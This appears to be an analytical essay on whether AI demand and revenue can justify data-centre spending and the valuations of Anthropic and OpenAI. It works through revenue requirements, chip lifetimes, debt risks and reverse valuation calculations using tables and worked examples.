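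Experiments give better evidence on output, but the best-known ones tested much older models. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant, and found that those with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Neither study measured profit. METR's result is a reason to be wary of surveys like McKinsey's, because people can misjudge whether AI helped them.

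*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from a project at MIT, became famous for claiming that 95% of organisations had seen no return on generative AI. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects, and it looked for measurable effects on profit soon after a pilot. The finding proved a poor guide to whether customers would keep paying. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue in the same period a year earlier.

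The prediction failed partly because AI spending is still too small to show up in most companies' profits. A company with revenue of $11 billion and expenses of $10 billion might spend 0.1% of its expenses, or $10 million, on Claude. If the work is worth twice what it costs, operating profit rises from $1 billion to $1.01 billion. Ordinary changes in sales or exchange rates would hide the gain.

Competition can also hide the benefit of AI. If every software company codes faster with AI, they may cut their prices, and their customers will get most of the benefit. The companies become no more profitable, but any that stopped paying for AI would fall behind. A few thousand heavy users can also support a model maker's revenue while most of the companies in a survey see no benefit.

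The same arithmetic is less reassuring about future growth. Few finance chiefs demand proof of a return on 0.1% of expenses. But if the company in the example spent 1%, or $100 million, and gained nothing, its profit would fall by a tenth, and its finance chief would certainly want such proof. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were already having second thoughts about their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. The weak evidence on profit is therefore a reasonable ground for doubting that spending can keep multiplying, though not a good reason to expect a collapse.

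### How easily customers switch

Customers can value AI highly and still pay any one model maker less, because they have alternatives. Model makers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its Claude Opus 5.5, released later, costs $4 and $20 respectively, and Huxiu says it does most tasks about as well. A customer who moves the same work to Opus cuts the bill by 60%. The customer would then have to use 2.5 times as many tokens for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same.

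So far, growth in usage has more than made up for lower prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. The effect could be much larger if rivals forced Anthropic to cut all its prices.

Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and US companies rent out access to Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. With such models, a coding tool can serve its users without paying Anthropic for every task. Model makers also drive customers away by competing with them. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

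Switching can be slower in a large company, which has to check a new model's security and adapt its software. Many companies avoid this delay by using several models from the start, so they can shift work between them when a better one comes out. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Michael Levine, finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, as saying "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

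Switching mainly threatens the value of individual model makers. It matters less to chip suppliers, because a customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic or an open-weight model still needs computing. But when competition pushes prices down, the same computing brings in less money to pay for the chips, which threatens the whole industry unless usage or efficiency rises enough to make up for it.

### Why OpenAI's sales went flat

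Press reports attribute the standstill in OpenAI's sales since September to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Some early testers disliked it, and it did no better on a test of coding agents than GPT-6, released two months earlier. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending in the week to December 3. GPT-6 Astra had 23.9% the same length of time after its release. The comparison exaggerates how easily customers leave, because OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models.

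The launch can't be the whole cause, because sales had already been nearly flat for weeks when it took place on November 17. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, but by only 1.9% from October 2 to November 25. Its estimate of $56 billion in annualised revenue is higher than OpenAI's own figure, so the timing of the slowdown is more useful than the amounts.

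Competition fits the timing better. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general test of ability at 40% of the cost per task. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 19 days later, and within four weeks it accounted for a third of spending on OpenRouter. In mid-October, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion that month.

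OpenAI's flat sales are therefore poor evidence that demand for AI as a whole has stalled. Some of Anthropic's extra revenue may have come from customers who would otherwise have spent more with OpenAI, though neither company's figures show how much. Better coding models don't fully explain the flat sales, because Huxiu reports that spending by individual users also grew less than OpenAI had expected, perhaps because people on fixed-price subscriptions have little reason to pay more.

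Anthropic had its own trouble a few months earlier. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's new model. The lead has shifted between companies within months, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's current lead is permanent.

### Fast growth as a forecast

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter and then stopped growing. A single company's fast growth can be a poor guide to even its next two months. Fast growth is a better guide for model makers as a group, because customers who leave one often go to another.

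The best sign of lasting demand in Anthropic's accounts is its net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, so it leaves out new ones. Customers who had already tried Claude were spending nine times as much, which is hard to explain by curiosity alone. But the figure doesn't show whether they had checked what they were getting for the money. Spending also can't keep growing this fast for long, because two more ninefold increases would take Claude from 0.1% of a customer's expenses to 8%.

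Customers' commitments to future spending have also grown more slowly than their current spending. Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In the third quarter, its revenue rose by 47%, while the value of its contracts for future service rose by 28%.

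## Working out the revenue the data centres must earn

Even if customers keep paying for AI, they may pay too little to cover the cost of the data centres. David Cahn, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known estimate of how much customers need to pay, and has updated it every year since 2023. His method is so simple that it leaves out important factors, such as how long the chips last.

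### Cahn's two multiplications

In September 2023, Nvidia was on course to sell AI chips at a rate of $50 billion a year. Sequoia's *AI’s $200B Question* assumed that each dollar spent on chips required another dollar for the energy to run them, which brought the total cost to $100 billion. It also assumed that the companies using the chips would spend half of their revenue on computing, so their customers would have to pay them $200 billion. Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question* repeated the calculation in June 2024, and *AI’s $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) did so again in July 2026.

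| | Nvidia's yearly chip sales | × 2 for other costs | × 2 for margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |

The chip sales in the last three rows are Cahn's totals divided by four. Using Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 would raise the required revenue to about $1.7 trillion.

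The $600 billion is the revenue that one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime, but Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, describes it as revenue needed every year. The two descriptions are equivalent only if spending stays level for as long as the chips last. While spending is growing, the revenue needed each year is lower than $600 billion, for the same reason that depreciation is lower than purchases. The four totals add up to the roughly $3 trillion that Cahn says all the chips bought since ChatGPT's launch must eventually earn.

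Cahn has also changed what the two doublings cover. The first covered energy in 2023, energy, buildings and backup generators in 2024, and the rest of the data centre's capital spending in 2026. The second originally left no profit for the cloud companies, but now includes their margin. Cahn got the same $1.5 trillion in July by doubling the $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026, so the result doesn't depend entirely on Nvidia's sales.

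In 2023, Cahn assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion in new AI revenue and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion. Even with these deliberately generous guesses, revenue fell $125 billion short of what the data centres had to earn. A year later, the gap was $500 billion. The 2026 version gives no such figure, and says that AI coding has made it clearer how data centres could earn their money back.

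### One gigawatt, step by step

A fuller calculation needs capital spending, useful life, running costs, a required return and a margin. As an example, a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Jensen Huang cited in The Information. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts chips at 60% to 70% of data-centre capital spending, so we assume $35 billion for computing equipment and $15 billion for the building, cooling and power connections.

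If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 15, annual depreciation is $7 billion on the equipment and $1 billion on the rest. Running a gigawatt of capacity all year takes $0.7 billion of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. Allowing $0.8 billion for staff, repairs and everything else brings running costs to $1.5 billion a year.

Investors want a return as well as their money back. The formula is the one that banks use for a mortgage with equal payments, where *r* is the required return and *n* the life in years:

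yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a 10% return, the payments are $9.2 billion for the equipment and $2.0 billion for the rest. These payments include the $8 billion of depreciation, so the return adds $3.2 billion.

A model maker's revenue must cover its other costs as well as the rent it pays to the data centre's owner. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. If a model maker spends 60 cents of each dollar on rent, its customers must pay it the rent divided by 0.6. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

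| | |
|---|---|
| Depreciation | 8.0 |
| Return to investors | 3.2 |
| Running costs | 1.5 |
| **Rent the owner needs** | **12.7** |
| Model maker's other costs and profit | 8.5 |
| **Revenue needed from customers** | **21.2** |

Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo reached almost the same answer, $20 billion per gigawatt (Pringle 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). The agreement is partly luck, because Apollo puts the yearly cost at only $7 billion but allows for profits at the cloud company, the model maker and the company that sells the final product.

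The next table changes one assumption at a time, again in billions of dollars a year.

| Change | Rent the owner needs | Revenue needed from customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 21.2 |
| Chips last 3 years | 17.5 | 29.2 |
| Chips last 7 years | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| Required return of 5% | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Required return of 15% | 14.5 | 24.2 |
| Running costs double | 14.2 | 23.7 |
| Data centre costs 20% less | 10.5 | 17.4 |
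| Rent takes 40% of customers' payments | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| Rent takes 80% of customers' payments | 12.7 | 15.9 |

Doubling the running costs raises the revenue needed by only 12%, so cheap electricity can't make a bad investment in a data centre profitable. If the chips last three years instead of five, the revenue needed rises by 38%. The split between rent and the model maker's other costs has an even larger effect. A price war that cut the model maker's margin would lower the revenue needed, but also leave less money for research and staff.

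A data centre costs nearly as much when part of it is idle, so it must earn nearly as much revenue. An owner who can rent out only 80% of it has to charge those customers about 25% more than if it were full.

### Why the published estimates differ

The estimates published in 2026 range from under $1 trillion a year to $6 trillion, partly because they measure different things. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) calculates what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX must earn. A second article by the same two Stanford economists, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), relays a comparison of several estimates by Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who had published his own estimate in July. The highest figure comes from the consultancy Bain, whose *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) argues that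 productivity gains alone won't pay for the investment. Pringle reports Apollo's estimate and a lower one by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion | Lifetime of one year's spending |
| Bernstein and Cummings | $13.1–18.7 trillion | Ten years in total |
| Williams's comparison | $2.4–3.0 trillion, added to present revenue from other sources | Each year by 2030 |
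| Apollo | $1.5–2 trillion | Each year by the end of 2028 |
| Bain | $6 trillion | Each year by 2031 |
| Zandi | $0.78 trillion | Each year by 2030 |

Bernstein and Cummings expect their six companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030. The low end of their revenue range would let the companies break even after covering their cost of capital, and the high end would match the returns on their existing businesses. These totals count the companies' own AI revenue, including rent from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not what customers pay those two. At the costs in the one-gigawatt example, $5.7 trillion would buy 114 gigawatts. Once all of it was running, customers would have to pay $2.4 trillion a year, which is the bottom of the range in Williams's comparison.

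The economists also estimate that the six companies would need $520 billion to $850 billion of AI revenue in the next year alone, three to four and a half times what they think the companies made in 2026. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reported that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. Tripling it ten times would multiply it by 59,000. In the economists' article, the companies need such a jump only once, to make up for a slow start.

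Bain's method is the simplest. It forecasts AI infrastructure spending of $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending equals 25% of revenue, roughly the ratio at cloud companies (Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*). Dividing the spending by 25% gives a required revenue of $6 trillion a year. The 25% comes from what companies usually spend, not from a calculation of what data centres cost. In the one-gigawatt example, replacing worn-out assets costs $8 billion a year, or 38% of what customers pay. Using 38% instead of 25% lowers the required revenue to $4 trillion. If the industry were growing in 2031, it would need even less, because much of the $1.5 trillion would pay for capacity that was not yet earning anything.

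Bain's forecast also rose quickly. A year earlier, Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025) reported the firm's estimate that $2 trillion in annual revenue would be needed by 2030. Spending plans have grown so much that an estimate can be out of date within months.

Zandi's requirement is much lower, apparently because he counts less capital. He expects revenue of $660 billion in 2030, $120 billion less than required, and says the shortfall after taxes is about 12% of all capital invested in AI. If the 12% refers to one year's shortfall, the capital can't be more than $1 trillion. The six companies that Bernstein and Cummings count have already spent $1.2 trillion since 2024.

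*After the AI Crash* (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that $5 trillion of investment requires $650 billion of revenue a year, or 13% of the sum invested. That estimate is low for another reason. Chips that last five years lose 20% of their cost a year, and investors need a return on top of that. The estimate could be right only if much of the money went into assets that last far longer.

Estimates of present AI revenue also differ widely. Bernstein and Cummings' figures imply about $180 billion a year for their six companies. Apollo says AI revenue must grow 2.3 to 2.6 times a year for two years to reach its target, which implies about $290 billion now. Williams's comparison puts the required revenue at five to six times the present level, which implies about $500 billion now. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found a fortyfold range in widely cited figures for 2025, from $37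 billion for US companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. An analyst who counts chip sales as AI revenue will find almost no gap between present and required revenue, because money invested in data centres is then counted as revenue too.

### Gains inside advertising and search

Meta sells little AI directly, yet it is one of the largest buyers of chips. Forecasters expect it to make about $180 billion of capital investments in 2026. At the example's costs, those investments must bring in about $46 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Meta's 2025 revenue, before any model maker's margin is added. An estimate that includes Meta's spending should therefore count the extra advertising income it earns from AI.

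Bain counts some of these gains. It expects consumer AI to bring in $200 billion to $400 billion by 2031 from subscriptions and advertising, and it expects chatbots to add another $100 billion to $200 billion or more by replacing much of web search. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* uses a narrower measure, counting only what consumers and businesses pay for AI applications, and counting each payment once. Bernstein and Cummings set their target in terms of added AI revenue, which could include income from a better advertising system.

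Only the net gain in revenue can pay for data centres. If Google earns $10 billion from advertisements in AI answers but loses $8 billion in advertising on ordinary search results, it has $2 billion more than before. Bain's search figure has the same problem, because part of the money would come from companies that are also paying for the chips.

### The optimists' case

AI revenue has recently grown faster than Apollo's path requires. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled, from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to $131 billion by late 2026. Bittencourt calls the path achievable but warns that such growth becomes harder as revenue gets larger, and OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is an early example.

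Pringle also cites a forecast by the bank UBS that AI revenue will exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030, growing 30% a year for six years. That would cover most of the estimates, but it implies about $640 billion of revenue in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic together sold about $4 billion. UBS must be counting much more than sales of AI models, so its forecast isn't evidence that customers will pay what Apollo's calculation requires. Bessemer Venture Partners, which invests in start-ups, expects cloud computing revenue to grow from $450 billion to over $3 trillion, but some of that growth would be unrelated to AI.

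The more ambitious case is that AI will make the whole economy larger. Bain's $6 trillion is about 5% of world output, and the firm says paying it would require adding about 1% to annual global growth. Economists' forecasts differ by far more than that. Wachter and Wachter expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, and contrast this with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. In the United States, 0.7% of output is about $220 billion a year, and model makers would receive only part of it. If Acemoglu is right, almost none of the published revenue requirements can be met.

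*the biggest bet in history* estimates that AI hardware must earn $417 billion a year to cover depreciation, or $667 billion to cover depreciation and return 15%. It puts the US wages paid for tasks that AI could do at $8.46 trillion. If AI companies kept half of what their customers saved, earning $667 billion would require saving customers $1.33 trillion a year, or 16% of those wages.

The essay also applies a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators historically kept only about 2% of the value of their inventions, and concludes that the industry couldn't recover its investment. This is too pessimistic, because Nordhaus measured profit beyond a normal return, whereas most of the $667 billion would only cover the cost of the hardware. A railway, for example, can earn back the cost of its track even if its passengers get nearly all the benefit.

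Bain is more pessimistic about sales of existing products, which it expects to bring in at most $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion. Self-driving vehicles and industrial automation could add $400 billion, and robots and simulation $900 billion. Even if search brings in the highest figure Bain gives, that leaves about $2.7 trillion for products that nobody sells yet.

Many of the optimists and pessimists disagree more about timing than about the final outcome. According to Peck, Goldman Sachs found that the largest companies' AI revenue is still below what they need to break even, but expects them to earn a return eventually. Cummings also expects trillions of dollars of profit, but not soon enough to justify the investments. Electricity supplied 5% of mechanical power in factories in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%, but chips bought in 2026 must earn a return sooner than that.

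### How long chips stay useful

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large technology companies of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia releases new chips every year or so, and Burry argued that equipment on such a short cycle doesn't stay valuable for six years.

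Companies choose the useful life of their equipment, within accounting rules, and must disclose it. Alphabet and Microsoft have used six years for servers. In January 2025 Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These opposite changes in the same month suggest honest uncertainty as much as manipulation. The choice has a large effect on profit. If $580 billion of the five largest spenders' 2026 investment goes on equipment, depreciation is $97 billion a year over six years and $193 billion a year over three.

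Nvidia answered that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. This shows that the chips still work, but not that they earned back their cost. In the one-gigawatt example, the owner needs $12.7 billion of rent to satisfy investors but only $1.5 billion to cover running costs, so rent could fall by almost 90% before switching the chips off made sense. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* applies this reasoning to rental rates. It finds that returns are high for the first three years, but that in the fourth a chip earns less than its full cost while still covering its electricity, so its productive life is closer to three years than to five.

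More recent rental prices support the companies. A one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, cost 40% more than in October 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Cahn predicted in 2024 that much better successors would make H100s lose value faster than buyers expected, but so far their rental prices have risen.

Shortages explain at least part of the rise. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) describes scarce chips and almost no spare capacity at TSMC. A customer who can't get a new chip will pay well for an old one. When supply catches up, old chips should lose value first, because the newer Blackwell chips can, according to SemiAnalysis, produce 30 times as much text per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier. Owners short of electricity might then replace old chips that still work, since newer ones would earn more from the same power.

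The useful life of a chip depends partly on demand. If customers spend less than expected, data centre owners' revenue falls and their old chips also lose value. An analyst who lowers the revenue forecast but still assumes a six-year chip life will underestimate the owners' losses.

### Who pays until the revenue arrives

*The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts expected 2026 capital spending at $892 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, or $836 billion without Oracle. In September 2025, forecasters expected the five to spend only $465 billion in 2026. The forecast for 2027 is now $1.13 trillion.

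These companies used to pay for such investments from their income, with plenty left over. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* puts the cash the largest cloud companies get from operations at $600 billion. If that figure covers the same five companies, their investments will exceed it by about $290 billion in 2026, so their combined free cash flow will be negative.

Alphabet's position has changed especially fast. In April, Dubach reported a forecast that its free cash flow would fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion in 2026, based on capital spending of roughly $180 billion. By October the spending estimate had risen to $278 billion. Unless cash from operations has risen by nearly as much, Alphabet's free cash flow will be far below zero. Amazon had only $11 billion of free cash flow over the year to early 2026, when it planned to spend $200 billion, and the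 estimate is now $262 billion. Meta's estimated spending is $180 billion, compared with about $116 billion of cash from operations in 2025, so it too will probably spend more than it takes in.

Part of the difference comes from borrowing. Tech Trenches' *Two Bubbles, One on Top of the Other* (2025, updated 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their average over the previous five years. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond. The companies have also signed leases that don't yet appear in their debt or capital spending. Anomaly Investments, in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, cites a Moody's figure of about $662 billion for data-centre leases that haven't started.

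In testimony to a US Senate committee in June, West (2026) called the shift from income to debt a strategic choice and a race to the bottom. Lewis (2026) answers such warnings by arguing that the largest companies still pay for most of their spending from established businesses and have more cash than debt. By Apollo's figures both are right, since $600 billion covers two thirds of the $892 billion. But the trend supports West, as Apollo says lenders are relying on operating cash flow to triple to $2 trillion. If cash flow only doubled, it would barely cover the capital spending forecast for 2027.

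Model makers have much less income to fall back on. About half of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is due by the end of 2030, which works out at about $107 billion a year until then. If sales continued at October's pace and computing took the same share of revenue as in the third quarter, Anthropic would have about $47 billion a year to spend on it. Its commitments therefore make sense only if sales more than double or investors make up the difference.

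OpenAI's spending commitments are harder to establish. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an interviewer had asked Sam Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Tech Trenches later put the commitments at roughly $600 billion by the end of the decade. The two figures cover different periods, so the lower one doesn't show that OpenAI cancelled anything. Even $600 billion averages about $120 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, more than the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2027.

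### How late revenue becomes a default

A data-centre company has to make its loan payments on fixed dates, even if its customers arrive late. In an invented example, a company borrows $4 billion in January 2027 at 9% interest and keeps $500 million in cash. It owes a year's interest that December, then five equal payments, one each December from 2028 to 2032. It expects customers to fill its capacity from January 2028, but half of them arrive a year late. The figures below are in millions of dollars, after running costs.

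| | Owed to lenders | Cash from customers, as planned | Cash from customers, as it turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1,028 | 1,150 | 500 |
| Each of 2029 to 2032 | 1,028 | 1,150 | 1,150 |

In December 2028, the company has $140 million left from its reserve and $500 million from customers. That is $388 million less than the payment due, so it defaults, even though its data centre will be full a month later and stay full. If the lenders waited and charged the usual 9% on the shortfall, the company could pay them everything by December 2032.

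Such delays are likely. Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data centres would fall behind schedule that year. An unfinished data centre earns no rent, but the interest on its loans keeps adding up. Customers can also be slow to arrive, because companies need time to reorganise their work around AI. Bernstein and Cummings expect this to take longer than investors have assumed.

Anthropic could run into the same problem on a larger scale. If its revenue stayed at October's pace and its commitments fell due evenly, it would be about $60 billion a year short of what it owed for computing, and the $146.6 billion it had at the end of September would run out in early 2029. The money it has since raised from the public would postpone that date, but a surge in sales in 2030 would still come too late unless it borrowed more.

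Alphabet can borrow for a century while it waits for customers, but a small cloud company that runs short of cash may have to accept whatever terms lenders offer that week. The company in the example could avoid default in 2028 by borrowing the missing $388 million at 16%, the yield that CoreWeave's bonds reached in October. It would still owe $87 million in December 2032, when its chips would be almost six years old.

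## Testing whether valuations exceed what sales can support

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that they rose 17% that day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. One way to test whether that is too much is to calculate how much Anthropic must sell for a buyer at that price to earn a decent return, and then judge whether such sales are plausible. Shareholders need higher sales than the owners of data centres do, because they get only what is left after Anthropic pays for computing.

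### Fifty times sales, or nine

A multiple is a company's price divided by a year's sales or earnings. Anthropic's multiple at a $1.75 trillion valuation depends heavily on which sales are counted.

| Yearly revenue | Amount | Price ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Last four quarters | $35.3 billion | 50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $67.8 billion | 26 |
| October's pace | $81 billion | 22 |
| Forecast for 2028 | about $195 billion | 9 |

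In August, according to a report carried by Euronext, investors were applying multiples to a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic's 2028 revenue. A multiple of nine seems modest because it is based on forecast sales nearly three times the present level.

Few companies have gone public at a multiple as high as 50. *Anthropic's third quarter results* (Shao, 2026) cites research by Jay Ritter of the University of Florida on 4,110 companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. Only 14 of them started out at more than 40 times their past year's sales, and those 14 returned less than the market on average. Fourteen companies are a small sample, though, and a multiple based on the past year's sales overstates how high a fast-growing company's valuation is relative to its current sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue a year earlier was $1.4 billion, a twelfth of the latest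 figure, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

The price also depends on how many shares one counts. Before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave a maximum of $1.02 trillion, while Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion*, took $1.4 trillion from the same day's filing. Singh (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion*, also found two valuations in the prospectus. The larger count is "fully diluted", which includes shares that staff, noteholders and others have a right to but don't yet hold. The $1.75 trillion figure also seems to use the larger count. On the smaller count, the company would have been worth about $1.3 trillion, or 19 times annualised third-quarter revenue. The larger count is the right one for a buyer, who will share future profits with all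 those people.

### From Anthropic's price back to its sales

Suppose a buyer at $1.75 trillion wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, and Anthropic pays no dividends in that time. The company must then be worth $4.54 trillion in late 2036. If investors at that point pay 20 times yearly earnings, it must earn $227 billion a year. If it keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, it needs revenue of $757 billion. In one line, with *r* as the required return and *n* as the number of years:

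revenue needed = price × (1 + r)^n ÷ (later multiple × profit margin)

Anthropic's sales would have to grow by 27% a year from the third quarter's annual rate of $67.8 billion. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Revenue needed, $ billion | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 27% |
| Required return of 8% | 630 | 25% |
| Required return of 12% | 906 | 30% |
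| Profit margin of 20% | 1,135 | 33% |
| Profit margin of 40% | 567 | 24% |
| Later multiple of 14 | 1,081 | 32% |
| Later multiple of 30 | 504 | 22% |
| New shares add 3% a year to the total | 1,017 | 31% |

Growth of 27% a year looks easy compared with Anthropic's past growth. If revenue tripled in the first year, it would need to grow only 16% a year for the next nine years. If the company met the forecast for 2028, it would need about 18% a year after that. But Anthropic would have to earn more than $200 billion in a year, and only a handful of companies have ever earned $100 billion, according to Ritter.

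The profit margin may be harder to reach than the growth. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a 30% margin after tax requires 38% before tax, which leaves 62 cents of each dollar of revenue for all costs. Computing alone took 58 cents in the third quarter, and staff, sales, marketing and partnerships took another 39 cents in the first half of the year. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) shows that computing costs fell over time from more than 250% of revenue to 48%. But the trend reversed in the third quarter, when computing costs rose 77% and revenue rose 47%. Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI told Shao that paying extra for computing can be rational when it gets a company to a new capability first.

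The assumption that investors will pay 20 times earnings in 2036 is also generous. Under the Gordon growth model, an investor who requires a 10% annual return should pay that much only if the company pays out all its profit and still grows by 5% a year forever. A company that has to reinvest a fifth of its profit to grow by 4% a year is worth about 13 times earnings. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, did a similar calculation in his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*. He found that Anthropic would need revenue of $1.2 trillion in ten years to support a price of $2 trillion, assuming a 30% margin and a 10% annual return. The formula above gives $865 billion for the same price, margin and return. The two results agree if investors in 2036 pay about 14 times earnings instead of 20.

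Damodaran also showed that the revenue needed rises from $1.2 trillion to nearly $2 trillion if the AI market takes 15 years to mature instead of ten, because investors want a return for each extra year.

### Analysts' valuations, from $144 billion to $1.48 trillion

Most analysts work forwards, from a forecast of sales to a price. Damodaran did this two days after Anthropic published its prospectus. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026), he valued the company at $1.48 trillion, assuming revenue close to $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin of 27–28%. The closing price on the first day of trading was 18% above his valuation. But his revenue scenarios ran from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, which give prices of about $460 billion and $3.5 trillion in the formula above. The market price falls well inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any price would.

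The research firm New Constructs is far more pessimistic. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reports its view that a price of $2 trillion requires profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and that Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion. With a 30% margin and a later valuation of 20 times profits, the $144 billion figure would require revenue of $62 billion in ten years, less than Anthropic already sells. New Constructs must therefore expect either shrinking sales or very thin profits, which are possible if rivals keep cutting prices.

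PitchBook calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Reaching that revenue from the third quarter's rate would take growth of 50% to 60% a year for four years. The third-quarter margin was 42% if all computing, including computing for research, counts as a cost. PitchBook calculated that the company's fair value would drop by 70% to 81% if the margin fell below 35%. Computing would then take more than 65 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 58 cents in the third quarter.

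Phalippou, who has written a book about valuing private companies, has a low opinion of such exercises. He argues that in valuing a public company "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics", and that nobody can forecast the AI industry even five years ahead. The wide range of results supports him. He is less critical of private-equity buyers, who work out the most they can pay to earn a target return and can later compare the company's performance with their plan. A reverse calculation likewise gives investors a figure to check Anthropic's progress against, though it doesn't forecast that the company will sell $757 billion. If revenue is below $110 billion in two years, for instance, Anthropic will have fallen behind the 27% path.

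### OpenAI at $1.25 trillion

The same assumptions give similar results for OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 1,750 | 1,250 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | 68 | 40 |
| Valuation ÷ that revenue | 26 | 31 |
| Latest sales pace | 81 | 50 |
| Valuation ÷ latest pace | 22 | 25 |
| Revenue needed in ten years | 757 | 540 |
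| Growth needed from latest pace | 25% | 27% |

OpenAI's multiple is slightly overstated in this comparison because it books only its own share of sales through Microsoft. Even so, its valuation is harder to justify. In the third quarter OpenAI's costs were more than twice its revenue, so it is much further from a 30% profit margin. Its sales have also been flat since September. If they stayed flat for a year, it would need to grow 30% a year for the following nine years. If it met its own forecast of $105 billion for 2027, about 20% a year would be enough.

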